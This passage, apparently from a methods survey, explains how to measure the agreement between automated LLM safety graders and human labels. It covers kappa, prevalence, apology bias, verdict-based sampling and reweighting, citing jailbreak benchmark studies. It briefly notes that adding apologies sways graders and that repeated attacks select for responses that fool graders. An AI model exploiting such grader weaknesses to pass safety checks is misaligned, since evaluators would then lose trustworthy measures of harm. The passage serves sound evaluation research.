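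How well a grader agrees with people can depend on the type of response. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared an automated pipeline with one person on 105 responses and found a kappa of 0.564. The pipeline matched 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help". It would therefore look reliable on a model that either complies or refuses, but would disagree with the person most of the time on one that usually offers a safe alternative.

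Wording alone can sway a grader. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer. In one test, the second response was a copy of the first with an apology and a statement of refusal added at the start. The harmful content was unchanged, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, Command R preferred the original by 49, and Command R Plus had almost no preference. Adding the apology to all responses from one of two competing models raised that model's win rate by up to 15 points.

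If most safe responses in a labelled set contain an apology, a grader can agree with the human labels just by recognizing apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders with higher human agreement weren't reliably less swayed by apologies. The graders' agreement with the majority of three annotators was only 62% to 71% overall, and below 60% for every grader on self-harm. A panel of three models chosen for their opposing biases did better than most single models, but apologies still swayed it.

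The kinds of harmful responses a model gives can affect its published rate. Suppose Grader A misses every harmful response that opens with an apology and catches all the others. If 20% of the harmful responses in the labelled set open that way, its sensitivity is 80%, as before. Now suppose two models each give harmful responses 5% of the time. If one apologizes before half of its harmful answers, A's sensitivity on that model would be 50%, and it would flag 6.3% of the model's responses as harmful. If the other never apologizes, A would flag 8.8%.

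The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, shows that such problems also occur in larger studies. Nine reviewers labelled 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, and one reviewer labelled the remaining 819. The benchmark's grader labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous, which gives a J of 0.46. The other scores depend on the share of responses that were hazardous, which the paper doesn't state. Kappa, for example, would be 0.46 if half were hazardous and 0.11 if 5% were.

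These error rates can't hold on the benchmark itself. A grader that flags 37.9% of safe responses and a larger share of hazardous ones must flag at least 37.9% of any collection, but the published unsafe rates are 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% for adversarial ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes both negative. Either the labelled responses were much harder to grade than those in the benchmark, or the two error rates are really shares of the grader's verdicts, so 37.9% of its flags and 16.4% of its passes were wrong.

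The published gap of 7.6 points between plain and adversarial requests would correspond to a real gap of 16.6 points if the percentages were true error rates that carried over, and 3.5 points if they were shares of verdicts that carried over.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against treating its rates as precise, and withholds each model's results by type of hazard until it can give margins of error. It still publishes grades based on a model's unsafe rate divided by a reference model's, and suggests that dividing cancels part of the grader's error. Division cancels the effect of missed harmful responses, but not the effect of false alarms, which subtraction would remove. With Grader A, a model with a true rate of 8% and a reference with 2% would get reported rates of 10.1% and 5.5%. The ratio would shrink from 4 to 1.8, and the model's grade would rise from "Poor" to "Fair".

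### When a grader chooses which responses people label

Researchers can rebuild a table if they chose responses by their true class, because sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one class, but not if they chose by a grader's verdict. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) chose by verdict, taking 76 responses its judge had labeled safe and 76 labeled unsafe. Annotators disagreed with 1.67% of the "safe" verdicts on average and 11.33% of the "unsafe" ones, and the paper concludes that the judge is strictly conservative.

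That would be true if the judge called half of all responses unsafe. If it flagged only 5% of the responses the sample came from, the same figures would imply a true rate of 0.05 × 0.887 + 0.95 × 0.017, or 6.0%, so the judge would understate harm. Its apparent sensitivity would fall from 98% in the sample to about 74%. The 1.67% figure is little more than one response in 76 per annotator, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

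*A Coin Flip for Safety* is a more extreme case, because its human labels cover only responses that a first grader, a version of StrongREJECT, had flagged. It describes 1,437 of these as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the shares as 78% and 22%. The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that responses became less common as the harm rating rose. If so, the first grader's precision was 22%.

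Such labels can't be used to measure the first grader's sensitivity, however many there are. The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by precision. The result is a lower limit on the rate of harmful responses, because this correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful responses that the grader missed.

The finding that gave the paper its title has the same restriction. Four other graders performed little better than chance on a subset of responses that the first grader had flagged, half of which were harmful. Suppose the first grader flags 200 of 10,000 responses, and 156 of those are harmless. Another grader wrongly flags half of the 156 and none of the 9,800 that the first grader passed. Its false-alarm rate would be 50% on the labelled responses and about 0.8% on all harmless ones. The low accuracy is more relevant to tests that draw many responses to each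 request and count any flag as a success, because such tests select for responses that fool graders.

Researchers also choose hard cases deliberately. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labeled 618 responses, including 341 on which the grader's five verdicts were split and 197 on which it had abstained. The counts give a kappa of 0.16 and a J of 0.21, but the paper rightly says that its figures describe the sample, not the whole collection. The person agreed with the grader on only 79% of the 80 responses where its five verdicts were unanimous, which is more worrying than the low kappa.

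Researchers can oversample hard cases without biasing an estimate if they know by how much and correct for it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) labelled 250 responses, with extra ones near the judge's cutoff, then weighted each band of scores by its size in the full set of responses. Switching from the judge's labels to the human ones would change the attack success rate by −3.4 to +7.2 points across the four conditions. The main results kept the same order, but the difference between the two extreme conditions would change by more than 10 points. The paper's kappa of 0.594 was calculated from the 250 labels without this weighting, so it describes agreement on a harder mix of responses than the judge normally grades.

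Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that does this daily at Pinterest. It estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy, in three steps:

1. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score. The item's chance of selection increases with both its score and its number of views, and a small constant keeps low-scoring items eligible.
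2. A language model labels the selected items. Specialists test it against their own labels before launch, and people later recheck a random subsample.
3. The estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much.

In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The main danger is that a violating item with a low score gets a large weight and can dominate a day's figure. Pinterest therefore tracks the effective sample size, which falls when a few items carry most of the weight.

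Reweighting corrects for how the items were chosen, but not for wrong labels. After reweighting, the language model's false alarms inflate the estimate as much as they would in a random sample. Dobi and colleagues offer the Rogan-Gladen correction as an option, but prefer to keep the main figure simple and monitor the error rates.

A team checking a grader can use a simpler version. Suppose Grader A has labelled a very large benchmark that resembles the rare set, and the team can collect 1,000 human labels. The team randomly draws 500 responses that A flagged and 500 that A passed. Flagged responses make up 7.8% of the benchmark but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.156 (7.8/50). Each passed response gets a weight of 1.844 (92.2/50).

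| | Labels as counted | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 256 | 40 |
| False negatives | 5 | 10 |
| False positives | 244 | 38 |
| True negatives | 495 | 912 |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The team finds about 261 harmful responses, whereas a random sample would contain about 50. The margin of error for the true harm rate falls from 1.35 points to 0.90. It would fall to 0.83 if the team took about 290 of the labels from flagged responses and 710 from passed ones, because most of the uncertainty about the harm rate comes from the many responses that A passed. Sensitivity is still the least reliable estimate, because it depends on about five missed responses. Finding one more would lower it from 0.80 to 0.77.

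### Pooling categories of harm

A labelled set usually covers several kinds of harm, and their prevalence can differ widely. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with two yes-or-no criteria. One applies to 80% of items and is easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9. The other applies to 5% and is hard, with a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions into one table gives about 0.85. (With equal numbers of items and matching label rates, the exact figure is 0.89.)

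Pooling categories raises kappa because the category itself predicts the human label. A grader that never reads the responses could flag everything in a category where 80% of responses are harmful and nothing in an equally large one where 5% are. Its kappa would be zero within each category, because its labels never vary there, but 0.75 when the two categories are pooled.

J has the same weakness, since it is zero in each category but 0.77 in the pooled table. A score that does not depend on overall prevalence can therefore still depend on how prevalence differs between categories. This can also happen when a labelled set combines two sources. In *JailbreakBench*, assuming that all 100 added examples count as harmless, a grader that flagged every response from the other source and none of the added ones would have a J of 0.53 and a kappa of 0.45.

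The average also has a drawback, because it gives a category with ten harmful responses as much influence as one with a thousand. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the pooled score, the average, and a third score calculated after combining the criteria into one verdict per item. They also ask authors who publish a single score to say which of these it is. Separate confusion tables for each harm category are even more useful, because readers can use them to recalculate the scores for any mix of categories and any prevalence.

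Suppose Grader A's 4% false-alarm rate is the average of 1% on fraud and 7% on self-harm, and its sensitivity is 80% on both. If 5% of the responses in each category are harmful, A would flag 7.8% of responses as harmful on a benchmark split evenly between the two categories, and 10.1% on one where 90% of the responses concern self-harm.
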